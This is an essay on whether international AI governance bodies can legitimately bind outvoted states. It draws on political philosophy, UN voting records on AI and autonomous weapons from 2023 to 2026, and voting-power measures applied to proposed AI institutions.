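Buchanan and Keohane argue that an international institution can be legitimate without global democracy or the consent of every state. Requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto over an institution's legitimacy. They accept that the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights is normally necessary, but they don't think it is sufficient, so they add three conditions. The more of these an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to rule.

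Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without violating those basic rights, and the transition would not be too burdensome. Institutional integrity means that what an institution does reasonably matches the procedures and goals it professes. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions, as a failure of integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN oversight bodies did not follow their own rules.

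Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also want it to publish usable information and give public reasons for its important policies. People must be able to dispute both officials' performance and the standards used to judge it. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but it was accountable to its biggest donors.

None of the three conditions limits how often the same state may lose. Buchanan and Keohane admit that a ban on human rights violations does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate international institutions and take more than their share of the benefits. The integrity condition comes closer. They argue that if the WTO claims to spread the gains from trade to all its members but consistently adopts policies that shut out the weaker ones, it undermines its own legitimacy. A member of an AI body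 could make the same complaint if it had joined on the promise of shared access to models and then lost every vote on access, but its case would be weaker if the body had made no such promise.

Lefkowitz thinks a losing state can have a duty to comply, rather than only a reason to go along when the body gets things right. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate over people if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by using their own judgement. National politicians know little about foreigners' interests and have strong incentives to put their own citizens first. An international body that makes a visible, good-faith effort to be fair might easily do better than they would, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a fair bargain.

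Christiano objects that Buchanan and Keohane do not explain why anyone should comply with a decision regardless of its content. If an institution tends to do good things, a state could follow it only when it does. He accepts that Raz's account addresses this question but thinks it fails in some cases, including one he adapts from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their weapons factory because a more committed scientist would run it better. To keep the post, he has to follow orders without question. He therefore acts better by treating the Nazis as an authority, since keeping him in the post slows production, but they plainly have no right to command him.

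Christiano concludes only that authority based on good results is weaker, because people disagree about what the results will be. Lefkowitz partly answers this problem by arguing that a state that picks which decisions to follow is relying on the same biased judgement the institution was supposed to correct, and that a grossly unjust regime gives its subjects no reason to trust its judgement over their own.

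His argument seems weaker when the majority is fixed. A losing state has reason to defer if the other members are honestly trying to find a fair rule. If the same countries vote together on every question, and the results always suit their own companies, they are more likely to be voting their interests than looking for a fair rule. The evidence for this would be weaker if they sometimes adopted rules that went against their own interests.

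### Power over those who always lose

The philosopher Philip Pettit analyzes legitimacy in terms of domination. In the republican tradition he follows, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person chooses not to. *Legitimate International Institutions* (Pettit 2010) extends this idea to states, which an international agency can dominate just as a state can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate in relation to its citizens, and Pettit asks what could do the same for an agency in relation to the states it regulates.

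On this view, a persistent minority has a complaint even if it has not yet lost anything important. In the earlier example of nine states, five always vote together. If the body can close data centres, the five can close one in any of the other four states whenever they like. Their restraint so far does not protect the four, because it depends on the five's continued goodwill. Neither the minority's signature on the treaty nor a good record of decisions removes that power. A state that loses just as often, but to changing coalitions, is in less danger because no single group can count on getting its way at that state's expense. The republican remedy is to give those subject to the power some control over it, including a way to contest decisions.

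The republican approach explains well why a minority might resent even a benevolent majority, but the minority would not necessarily be freer outside the body. A small country could escape the five states' votes and still be exposed to one powerful neighbour, or to a foreign company whose model runs its hospitals and banks.

### When a state refuses rules on frontier AI

Consent is most attractive as a basis for authority when refusal leaves everyone roughly where they were. A country that stays out of a fisheries research programme loses the research and harms nobody. Frontier AI is different if the systems are as dangerous as many of their developers fear. If a company in one country trained a model that helped somebody release an engineered virus, people would die as readily in countries that had chosen not to join an AI treaty as in member states.

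A holdout can also create risks for others. If thirty states require safety tests, developers may move their training runs to the one that does not. In that case, many of the accounts above support some pressure on the holdout. Preventing mass deaths across borders plausibly belongs to peace and security, one of Christiano's mandatory aims. A government that rejects the tests to attract business from countries that require them is free riding, so its refusal gives it no immunity. Lefkowitz would reach a similar result more directly, since a rule against exporting danger resembles a rule against exporting pollution.

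This argument covers only some of the powers an AI body might have. Tests, inspections and halts to dangerous training runs deal directly with harm to other countries. Rules about how members divide licence revenue, or which political opinions a chatbot may express to a country's own citizens, usually do not. A majority could not justify binding an unwilling state on those subjects merely by pointing out that AI in general is dangerous.

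The argument from risk across borders can also favour the minority. Suppose a lax majority licenses a training run that four states consider reckless. Those four will bear a risk they voted against and cannot avoid. If risk across borders justifies overriding a state that wants to train, it is also a reason to restrain a majority that wants to train. The four would still need to show that their fear was reasonable, since otherwise any state could stop any project by claiming to be afraid.

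Critics of compulsion can accept all this and still worry about who would judge whether a refusal is unreasonable. Christiano leaves that decision to the community of states. In a body with a fixed majority, the states making it would be the same ones that had outvoted the refuser. He also sees a related danger, that when powerful states press others to cooperate, the result may be a kind of "neo-imperial imposition".

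That danger could easily arise with frontier AI. Christiano relies on the near-unanimity of climate scientists to identify an irrational refusal, but experts on AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and which systems could cause one. A government might reasonably reject a compute threshold because it expects smaller, more efficient models to become just as dangerous, and propose controls on deployment instead. A country with leading AI companies could also describe its own lead as a safeguard and a competitor's progress as a threat. A safety rule adopted on that basis would protect those companies' market share.

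Weak states would also be easier to compel than powerful ones. A coalition can threaten to withhold chips, loans or trade from a small state that hosts one large data centre, but it has far less leverage over a nuclear power that makes its own chips. If only weak states have to comply, the rule may leave the largest risks in place while keeping newcomers out of the industry, and it becomes hard to believe that safety justifies the rule.

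The danger can be real even when the majority might be using it as a pretext, and a small state can endanger others just as a large one can. But because a pretext is possible, the majority should have to offer stronger proof than its own word. It could start by applying the same tests to its members' own developers and by responding seriously and publicly to the refusing state's alternative. It would be better still if someone outside the majority judged the refusal. If a coalition won't accept any of these constraints, others have good reason to suspect its motives.

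### Compared with what?

The realistic alternative to an AI body that decides by majority is a world in which a few governments and companies decide which systems to build, and everyone else lives with the results. Majority rule looks bad compared with an ideal in which every state agrees to every rule, but most states now have no frontier developer and no vote on any training run. They are already in the position of a persistent minority, and they lack the seat that a minority in such a body would have.

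These states could be better off in such a body even if they usually lost its votes. Membership might give them access to inspection reports, a right to hear the majority's reasons and a chance to form coalitions. Buchanan and Keohane observe that most members of multilateral institutions are weak states, which generally have less to fear from powerful states acting within these institutions than outside them. This is truer of bodies that give each state one vote than of those that weight votes by money or computing capacity.

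Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), criticise the tendency to judge AI governance only by its outcomes. They argue that legitimacy also requires at least a democratic minimum in how decisions are made, and that much existing global AI governance lacks properties necessary for legitimacy. Their criticism applies to the present arrangement at least as strongly as to a majority body. It would also apply to a new organisation that gave most members a seat but no real influence.

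Joining an international body could leave weak states worse off than having no such body. A powerful government that acts alone has to defend its conduct as its own. If it wins a vote for the same conduct, it can describe the result as international law, and the outvoted members become legally bound to cooperate with a policy they were previously free to oppose. They may also find it harder to set up a rival organisation. A seat is therefore worth having only if it gives them real influence or information.

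The comparison is different for the few countries with leading developers. They now decide for themselves, and would give up control to members with less expertise and perhaps an interest in slowing them down. Comparative benefit, as Buchanan and Keohane define it, is about what the institution provides overall, so it does not settle how much one member may lose for the sake of the rest. But these countries are now free to impose risks on people who have never agreed to them, and losing that freedom is a weaker grievance than losing control over matters that affect only their own citizens.

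The alternatives also include voluntary arrangements, such as a treaty among willing states or several regional bodies that learn from one another. Christiano would prefer these where they work. Whether they would work for frontier AI depends on how much damage the states outside could do. A majority would have little excuse for binding a few holdouts that could not seriously endanger the rest. The case for binding them would be much stronger if one unregulated training run could undo everyone else's precautions, because voluntary agreement would then fail to achieve its purpose.

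## Who would keep losing votes on AI?

Whether a majority could justify binding dissenting states depends partly on which states they are. Governments have voted on AI at the United Nations every year since 2023. None of these votes created binding rules, but they offer some evidence of how states would divide in a body that could create them. Since late 2025 the United States has been on the losing side most often, and it is much larger and more powerful than the minorities that the philosophical examples suggest.

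### The vote on the scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern the technology. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which the European Union's speaker welcomed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

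The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, which is hard to interpret because some may have been absent or preferred not to take a side, and a member that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote. Even if all 72 had voted no, the appointments would have passed by 117 to 74.

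The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. She objected mainly to the UN having a role at all. On the day of the founding resolution, the United States had made a similar complaint about a text unrelated to AI, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 votes to 1. Some of its defeats on AI may reflect its objections to the UN, and might not recur in a different organisation.

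Ukraine held back for another reason. It supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, an expert it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

Nine months later, a text on AI governance met far more opposition. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, considered a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Only 41 per cent of UN members voted for it, and it would have failed if 23 of the abstainers had voted no. The losing side had many possible allies, unlike the two states that opposed the panel.

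### Weapons and nuclear command

The longest series of votes concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Draft resolutions on these weapons normally go first to the First Committee, where all UN members can vote on disarmament questions, and then to the full General Assembly. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the 2023 debate on the first one, where Egypt's delegate argued that an algorithm must never have full control over a decision to kill.

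The United States voted for the texts of 2023 and 2024, then against those of 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 the First Committee passed that year's text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On 29 October 2026, during the First Committee's session, 163 states supported a call to negotiate rules. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the nine that abstained.

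The First Committee voted on two other military texts in November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee approved a general text on military AI by 166 to 5, and a narrower one on the risks of building AI into nuclear weapons' command and communication systems by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France and North Korea among the opponents of the nuclear text.

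The nuclear-armed states again did not join the others in 2026. At a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states urged that these weapons stay under full human control, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported in December. All nine countries known or believed to have such weapons stayed away, including India. India accepted the principle of human control, though not the treaty. In October, an Indian delegate had told the UN that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

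| Date | Subject and body | For–against–abstaining | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons, First Committee | 156–5–8 | Five states, including Russia and the United States |
| November 2025 | Military AI, First Committee | 166–5–5 | Five states, including Russia and the United States |
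| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command, First Committee | 115–8–44 | Eight states, including Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Russia and the United States |
| February 2026 | Scientific panel, Assembly | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons, First Committee session | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
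| November 2026 | AI governance, Second Committee | 79–57–47 | 57 states, after US and EU objections |

Russia opposed every weapons text but not the scientific panel. India and Mali opposed the first text on autonomous weapons but not those of 2024 or 2026. Only the United States opposed both the scientific panel and the October 2026 text on autonomous weapons, and its run of defeats began after its government changed in January 2025.

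### A test for persistence

Suppose the coin-tossing body described earlier had 15 members instead of nine, still voting independently at even odds. Each member would have about a 40% chance of losing any given vote, and about a 1 in 10,700 chance of losing ten in a row. Bad luck would therefore be a poor explanation if a state lost its first ten votes in such a body.

A losing streak is weaker evidence of a persistent minority if someone searched the voting record to find it. Over 100 votes, a given member has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of losing ten in a row at some point, and the chance that at least one of the 15 members does so could be as high as 8 per cent. An investigator should therefore choose the subject and the period before counting defeats.

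It also matters who else lost, because a group that keeps losing together is probably facing the same majority. In the coin-tossing body, when one member loses, any given other member also loses about 37 per cent of the time. If a member lost ten votes there, the chance that a particular other member lost all ten with it would be about 1 in 22,000.

Even a group that passes both checks might not be a persistent minority, because past votes do not determine the next one. The pattern should also have a lasting reason, such as a shared industry, military alliance or level of income. On autonomous weapons, for example, the United States voted in favour twice and then against several times. That change looks more like the result of an election than of a permanent national interest, and another election could reverse it.

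UN votes violate almost every assumption of the coin-tossing model. The odds are not even. Sponsors usually propose texts they expect to pass, and every draft in the table did pass, so a state that opposes a draft will nearly always lose. If 168 states tossed coins, a result as lopsided as 163 to 5 would almost never occur.

States also do not decide independently. In the debate on the panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, and Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other states. The votes are not independent of one another either, because states vote on similar texts each year. Four years of votes on autonomous weapons may be one disagreement counted several times.

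The record also leaves out many disagreements. The United Nations reports that the First Committee adopted 14 of its 63 texts in 2025 without a vote, so no country is recorded as losing on those texts. The United States has a recorded defeat on the scientific panel only because it asked for a vote in February, after not asking for one in August. For all these reasons, the coin-tossing figures are more useful for a future AI body with closely contested votes than for the UN, where a defeat by 163 to 5 is not plausibly due to luck.

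### Do the divisions reinforce one another?

States could divide over AI according to their computing resources, alliances, level of development or attitude to safety rules. If the same states were on the same side of all four divisions, one majority could outvote the rest on every subject. If each division grouped the states differently, a state that lost on one subject would find new partners on the next.

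A few countries have far more computing resources than the rest. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. It and China together hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. In low-income countries, only 27 per cent of people have access to the internet. The United States and China took opposite sides in the debate on the UN's panel, but they might well vote together on whether countries with large computing resources should share them, since both would be expected to do so.

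Alliances don't predict the votes on weapons well. The United States has voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and France joined them in the vote on nuclear command. Whether a country has a weapon, or expects to build one, seems to explain these votes better, though not completely, since Argentina and Burundi have also voted with this group and have no nuclear weapons.

Level of development is a more plausible source of a lasting majority. Most UN members are developing countries, and the Group of 77 and China has consistently asked for their fair inclusion in AI governance. If an AI body gave each state one vote, this coalition could outvote the rich countries whenever it agreed on how to divide licence fees or computing time. But its members might not agree, because India and Brazil have their own AI industries to consider, while a poorer country might care more about cheap access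 to foreign models.

The last division, over safety rules, is the hardest to interpret. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored the founding texts of fifteen AI institutions and agreements on how strongly they emphasised different principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. All eight texts from Western-led or like-minded groups scored below zero, from −0.5 for the Seoul summit of 2024 to −2 for the EU's AI Act. China's proposed organisation and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies each scored +2, the African Union's strategy scored +1.5, and the UN's panel and Dialogue scored 0.

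The formula subtracts development from safety or the reverse, so it assumes that the two divide the world along the same line, and the results cannot confirm it. A text that strongly emphasised both would score about the same as one that mentioned neither. A poor country could want both cheap access to AI and strict testing of the most dangerous systems, and the index would not show it. The scores also describe what institutions profess, which may differ from how their members vote. Guey and colleagues read their scores as a sign that a second pole is forming in AI governance, but the record of the organisation they place at its centre suggests that this pole is rather loosely united.

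### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories. The full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) includes Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Serbia.

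Eight more states had signed by the end of that month, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

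According to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), WAICO is meant to help its members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. None of these tasks requires the power to bind an unwilling state. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement covers WAICO's purposes and seat but not its voting rule. A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues observed that WAICO's public design still left open who would fund it and who would make its decisions.

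Its membership is more informative because it shows which governments are willing to join a Chinese-led organisation that emphasises development. If all 38 members voted together at the UN, they would have about a fifth of the votes, enough to matter but far short of a majority.

They do not vote together on autonomous weapons. Russia and Belarus opposed the text of October 2026, while China and Iran abstained. Two other founding members, Brazil and Algeria, had been campaigning for binding rules. In September, Brazil called for them on behalf of 47 states and Algeria on behalf of the African countries, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Russia's position on this subject was closer to that of the United States than to Brazil's.

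Signing the agreement doesn't seem to require states to abandon other partners either. Georgia joined the European Union's statement welcoming the UN panel in February and signed up to WAICO in July. China has even invited the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports.

According to the same report, observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains against China. So far, countries have divided differently on different AI issues, but this rivalry could make them divide the same way on each. If a country could buy advanced chips only by joining one side, its alliances, computing supply and votes might all align with that side. A small country on the less popular side would then have good reason to expect to lose votes on every subject.

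Many governments may not yet have a settled position. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. The blocs that would matter in a binding organisation might form only after its decisions began to burden its members.

### Weak minorities and powerful ones

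Paraguay and the United States lost the same vote in February 2026, but they would be in very different positions if an AI body with binding powers kept outvoting both. The United States could leave and still have its data centres, chip designers and leading developers, and the body would then have no authority over many of the systems it was created to govern. If Paraguay left, it would still depend on technology that other countries control, and few of the remaining members would notice its absence.

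A powerful minority that loses a vote can also pursue the issue in a body where it has a veto. In November 2026, three weeks after losing the vote on autonomous weapons by 163 to 5, the United States, Russia and Israel attended a conference in Geneva of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That body works by consensus, so any one of them could block a proposal, and the three got much of what they wanted. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the conference agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

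The two largest military powers can also deal with each other directly. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that the United States told the Geneva conference that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at the Asia-Pacific summit. The United States still declined to support a binding treaty. Such talks let Washington and Beijing settle questions that concern everyone without winning a vote or asking the other 191 members of the UN.

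Weak states have little of this freedom. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and complained that "unilateral coercive measures" were widening the gap between countries, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is a substantial regional power, but it cannot get access to American technology by winning a vote. A poorer country without large AI developers of its own would have even less to bargain with. If the members of an AI body controlled access to advanced models, such a country might be formally free to leave but too dependent on that access to do so.

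A weak state usually has a stronger complaint than a powerful one. On Pettit's account, a state is dominated when others can interfere in its affairs at will, and a powerful state is much better able to prevent this. But a powerful state would do more damage by leaving, so other governments have a stronger motive to satisfy it. If an organisation granted protections according to how much its members feared losing each state, it could end up protecting the states that needed it least. The voting rules proposed for AI bodies would also matter, since a state with many votes may seldom be in the minority.

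### From resolutions to binding rules

The Geneva conference also suggests that the group of opponents can change a lot when a text might be binding. RBC-Ukraine reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. None of the six was among the five states that had voted against the resolution in October, so counting those votes would have missed most of the military powers that resisted a treaty in November.

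The fall from 163 supporters to about 100 is smaller than it looks, because only 128 states belong to the weapons convention. As a share of membership, support fell from about 84 per cent to about 78 per cent. The change in which states objected is more important than the change in their number.

China moved in the other direction. It abstained in October, but in Geneva it was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. This may be less of a change than it seems. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position deliberately ambiguous, because China supports a binding instrument only once conditions have matured.

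A vote on a recommendation has few consequences for a government. It can support a popular text to please its partners, knowing that it will not have to change its weapons programme or admit an inspector. It can also oppose a harmless text to avoid setting a precedent, or to make a point about the UN. Binding rules remove the temptation to support a text just to please partners, and they give a government more to lose by opposing a harmless one. They also change who votes, because states that expect to lose may never join. Those that do join will try to weaken the rules beforehand.

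These effects do not all push in the same direction, so there is no simple way to correct the UN record for them. The United States might oppose a binding rule more firmly than it opposes a resolution, or it might accept such a rule in a smaller body where it had more influence. Many of the 163 states that called for rules on autonomous weapons have no such weapons to give up, and would face a harder choice over a licence fee or an inspection at home.

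## How much power would the proposed voting rules leave to a minority?

The General Assembly gives each state one vote on non-binding texts. Several writers have proposed rules for bodies that could bind states on AI, and the same country would fare very differently under each proposal. The United States, which lost a General Assembly vote by 163 to 5 in October 2026, would win every ordinary vote in a body designed by the research organisation Forethought. It could lose by 14 votes to 1 in a proposed International Superintelligence Agency, but nobody could outvote it under an agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

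### A vote that cannot change anything

A member's voting power is the chance that its vote changes the result, which can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes in a company, and a motion needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, so the smallest shareholder has as much voting power as either of the others.

The usual way to calculate voting power is the Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to attack weighted voting in local government. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946. A member's score is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which the proposal would pass with the member's support and fail without it. This is the member's chance of deciding the vote if all the others toss coins.

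The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, which began work in 1958, is the standard example. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members can vote in 32 ways, which gives these scores:

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Cases in which it decides | Voting power |
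|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 of 32 | 0.31 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 of 32 | 0.19 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 of 32 | 0 |

Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, even though it had a quarter of West Germany's votes with less than 1 per cent of its population. It could decide a vote only if the other members had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, but they all had even numbers of votes, so their total was always even.

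The one exception was when the Council acted without a proposal from the European Commission, because the 12 votes then also had to come from at least four members. Luxembourg could decide the result if the three large states were the only others in favour, which is one of the 32 ways the other five members could vote. Luxembourg also had influence in other ways, because the treaty required unanimity on many subjects and ministers usually looked for agreement before voting.

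When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, the members renegotiated the voting weights. Luxembourg then had 2 of the 58 votes, and a qualified majority required 41. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its voting power rose from zero to about 2 per cent. A small state that bargained only over its share of the votes would have thought it was losing power.

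### Fixed blocs and vetoes

In a council of 15 that decides by simple majority, eight votes carry a proposal if everyone votes. A member can change the result only when the other 14 split seven to seven. They can vote in 16,384 ways, of which 3,432 are even splits, so each member has a voting power of 0.21.

Suppose that nine of the 15 members always vote together. None of the remaining six ever decides a vote, because the other 14 members never split evenly, and the nine outvote the six even if they unite. The Banzhaf measure still gives each of the six 0.21, because it counts all 16,384 combinations of the other members' votes equally, including the many in which the nine disagree.

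Even a bloc without a majority can take away most of the others' power. If seven members always vote together and the other eight vote independently, one of the eight can decide the result only when the remaining seven all oppose the bloc, which happens once in 128 votes. Against a bloc of five, an independent member decides about 7 per cent of votes. Unlike the six, though, the eight can outvote the bloc by uniting.

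Even occasional dissent within a bloc can also change the figures considerably. Suppose the nine favour a proposal, the six oppose it, and each of the nine independently breaks ranks one time in ten. Each member of the six then decides the result 17 per cent of the time, close to the 21 per cent it would have if every member voted by coin toss. The figure falls to 6 per cent if each of the nine breaks ranks one time in 20, and to 0.3 per cent at one time in 100. But members of a disciplined bloc may break ranks only when the bloc can spare their votes, in which case the minority would never win despite frequent dissent.

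The Banzhaf measure excludes alliances by design, because people who write a treaty cannot know which alliances will exist in 30 years. It can still identify rules that are plainly defective because they leave a member powerless even when everyone votes at random. But a score of 0.21 does not reflect the weaker position of a state that already faces nine hostile votes.

Scores can also mislead about vetoes. The UN Security Council has 15 members, and a substantive resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If every member votes yes or no at random, a permanent member's vote decides the result only 5 per cent of the time, and an elected member's 0.5 per cent. By this measure a permanent member has a quarter of the power of a member in the simple-majority council, although no substantive resolution can pass if it votes no. Its score is low because random voting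 would pass only 2.6 per cent of proposals, so it would seldom have one to block.

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman therefore proposed measuring the power to prevent action separately. His measure is the share of successful proposals that a member could have stopped by switching sides. A permanent member of the Security Council scores 100 per cent, an elected member 10 per cent, and a member of the simple-majority council 21 per cent. A state that mainly fears harmful decisions should care about this score, but a state that wants new safety rules also needs to know how often it could get one passed.

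### Penrose's square-root rule

These calculations treat each state as one voter, but most states contain millions of people. Penrose argued that a country's voting power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population if every citizen is to have the same chance of affecting the result.

In his reasoning, a citizen affects the outcome only by deciding the vote at home when the country's delegate then decides the vote in the assembly. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, a citizen's chance of breaking a tie at home falls with the square root of the number of voters. The chance is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country with 100 million. Each voter in the larger country has a tenth of the influence at home, so its delegate needs ten times the voting power of the smaller country's delegate, rather than 100 times, to give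 citizens of both countries equal influence.

Weighting votes by the square root of population is a compromise between counting states equally and counting people equally. India would have about 380 times as much voting power as Tuvalu, although India's population is about 145,000 times larger, and China would have about twice as much as the United States. Poland argued unsuccessfully for square-root weights in the EU's 2007 treaty negotiations.

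The square-root rule fails at both stages when voters form blocs. If 100 million voters each tossed a coin, the margin would typically be about 10,000 votes. Real elections of that size usually produce margins in the hundreds of thousands or millions, because people in the same country share parties, news and interests. If the typical margin grows in proportion to the population, a citizen's chance of breaking a tie shrinks in the same proportion. Giving citizens equal influence would then require each country's power to be proportional to its population, and the square-root rule would give large countries too little.

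In the assembly, square-root weights favour a population divided among several countries that vote together. One country of 100 million people would have a voting weight of 10, while four countries of 25 million would have 5 each, or 20 in all. If the four always agree, their citizens have twice the votes only because of their borders. If all 15 states in a council had equal populations, Penrose's rule would give them one vote each, which would not help six states facing a bloc of nine.

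### A project in which Washington has 52 per cent

The clearest case of weighted voting among the AI proposals is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

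The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Only countries would have votes, allocated according to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that comply with the project's rules on training, and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

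Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would decide all of them. Its voting power would be 1, and every other member's would be 0, as Luxembourg's was. These decisions could be important. The draft treaty bars members from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP unless the project approves. Its list of major decisions includes neither these approvals nor changes to the threshold, so on its wording the United States alone could decide whether a Japanese or German company may train a frontier model.

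Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting the values developers train into it. In Forethought's summary, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This is a concurrent majority, meaning that a proposal has to win separately in each of several groups. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix mentions only two thirds of the vote share.

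Without the founders' separate vote, a great deal depends on whether equity that carries no vote counts in the total:

| Equity that counts in the total | Total (points) | US share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, with or without votes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders' 67 points, plus all 23 for sale, bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' 67 points, plus half of the 23, with companies buying the rest | 78.5 | 66.2% | 0.3 |
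| Founders' 67 points, plus the reserved 10, with companies buying all 23 | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Founders' 67 points only | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

If only voting equity counts, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself until other countries hold more than 11 points of equity. The plan sells equity in stages, so other countries might hold none at the start, which would give the United States nearly 78 per cent of the votes. The draft lists treaty amendments among the major decisions, so the United States could rewrite the voting rule on its own before any other country had bought equity.

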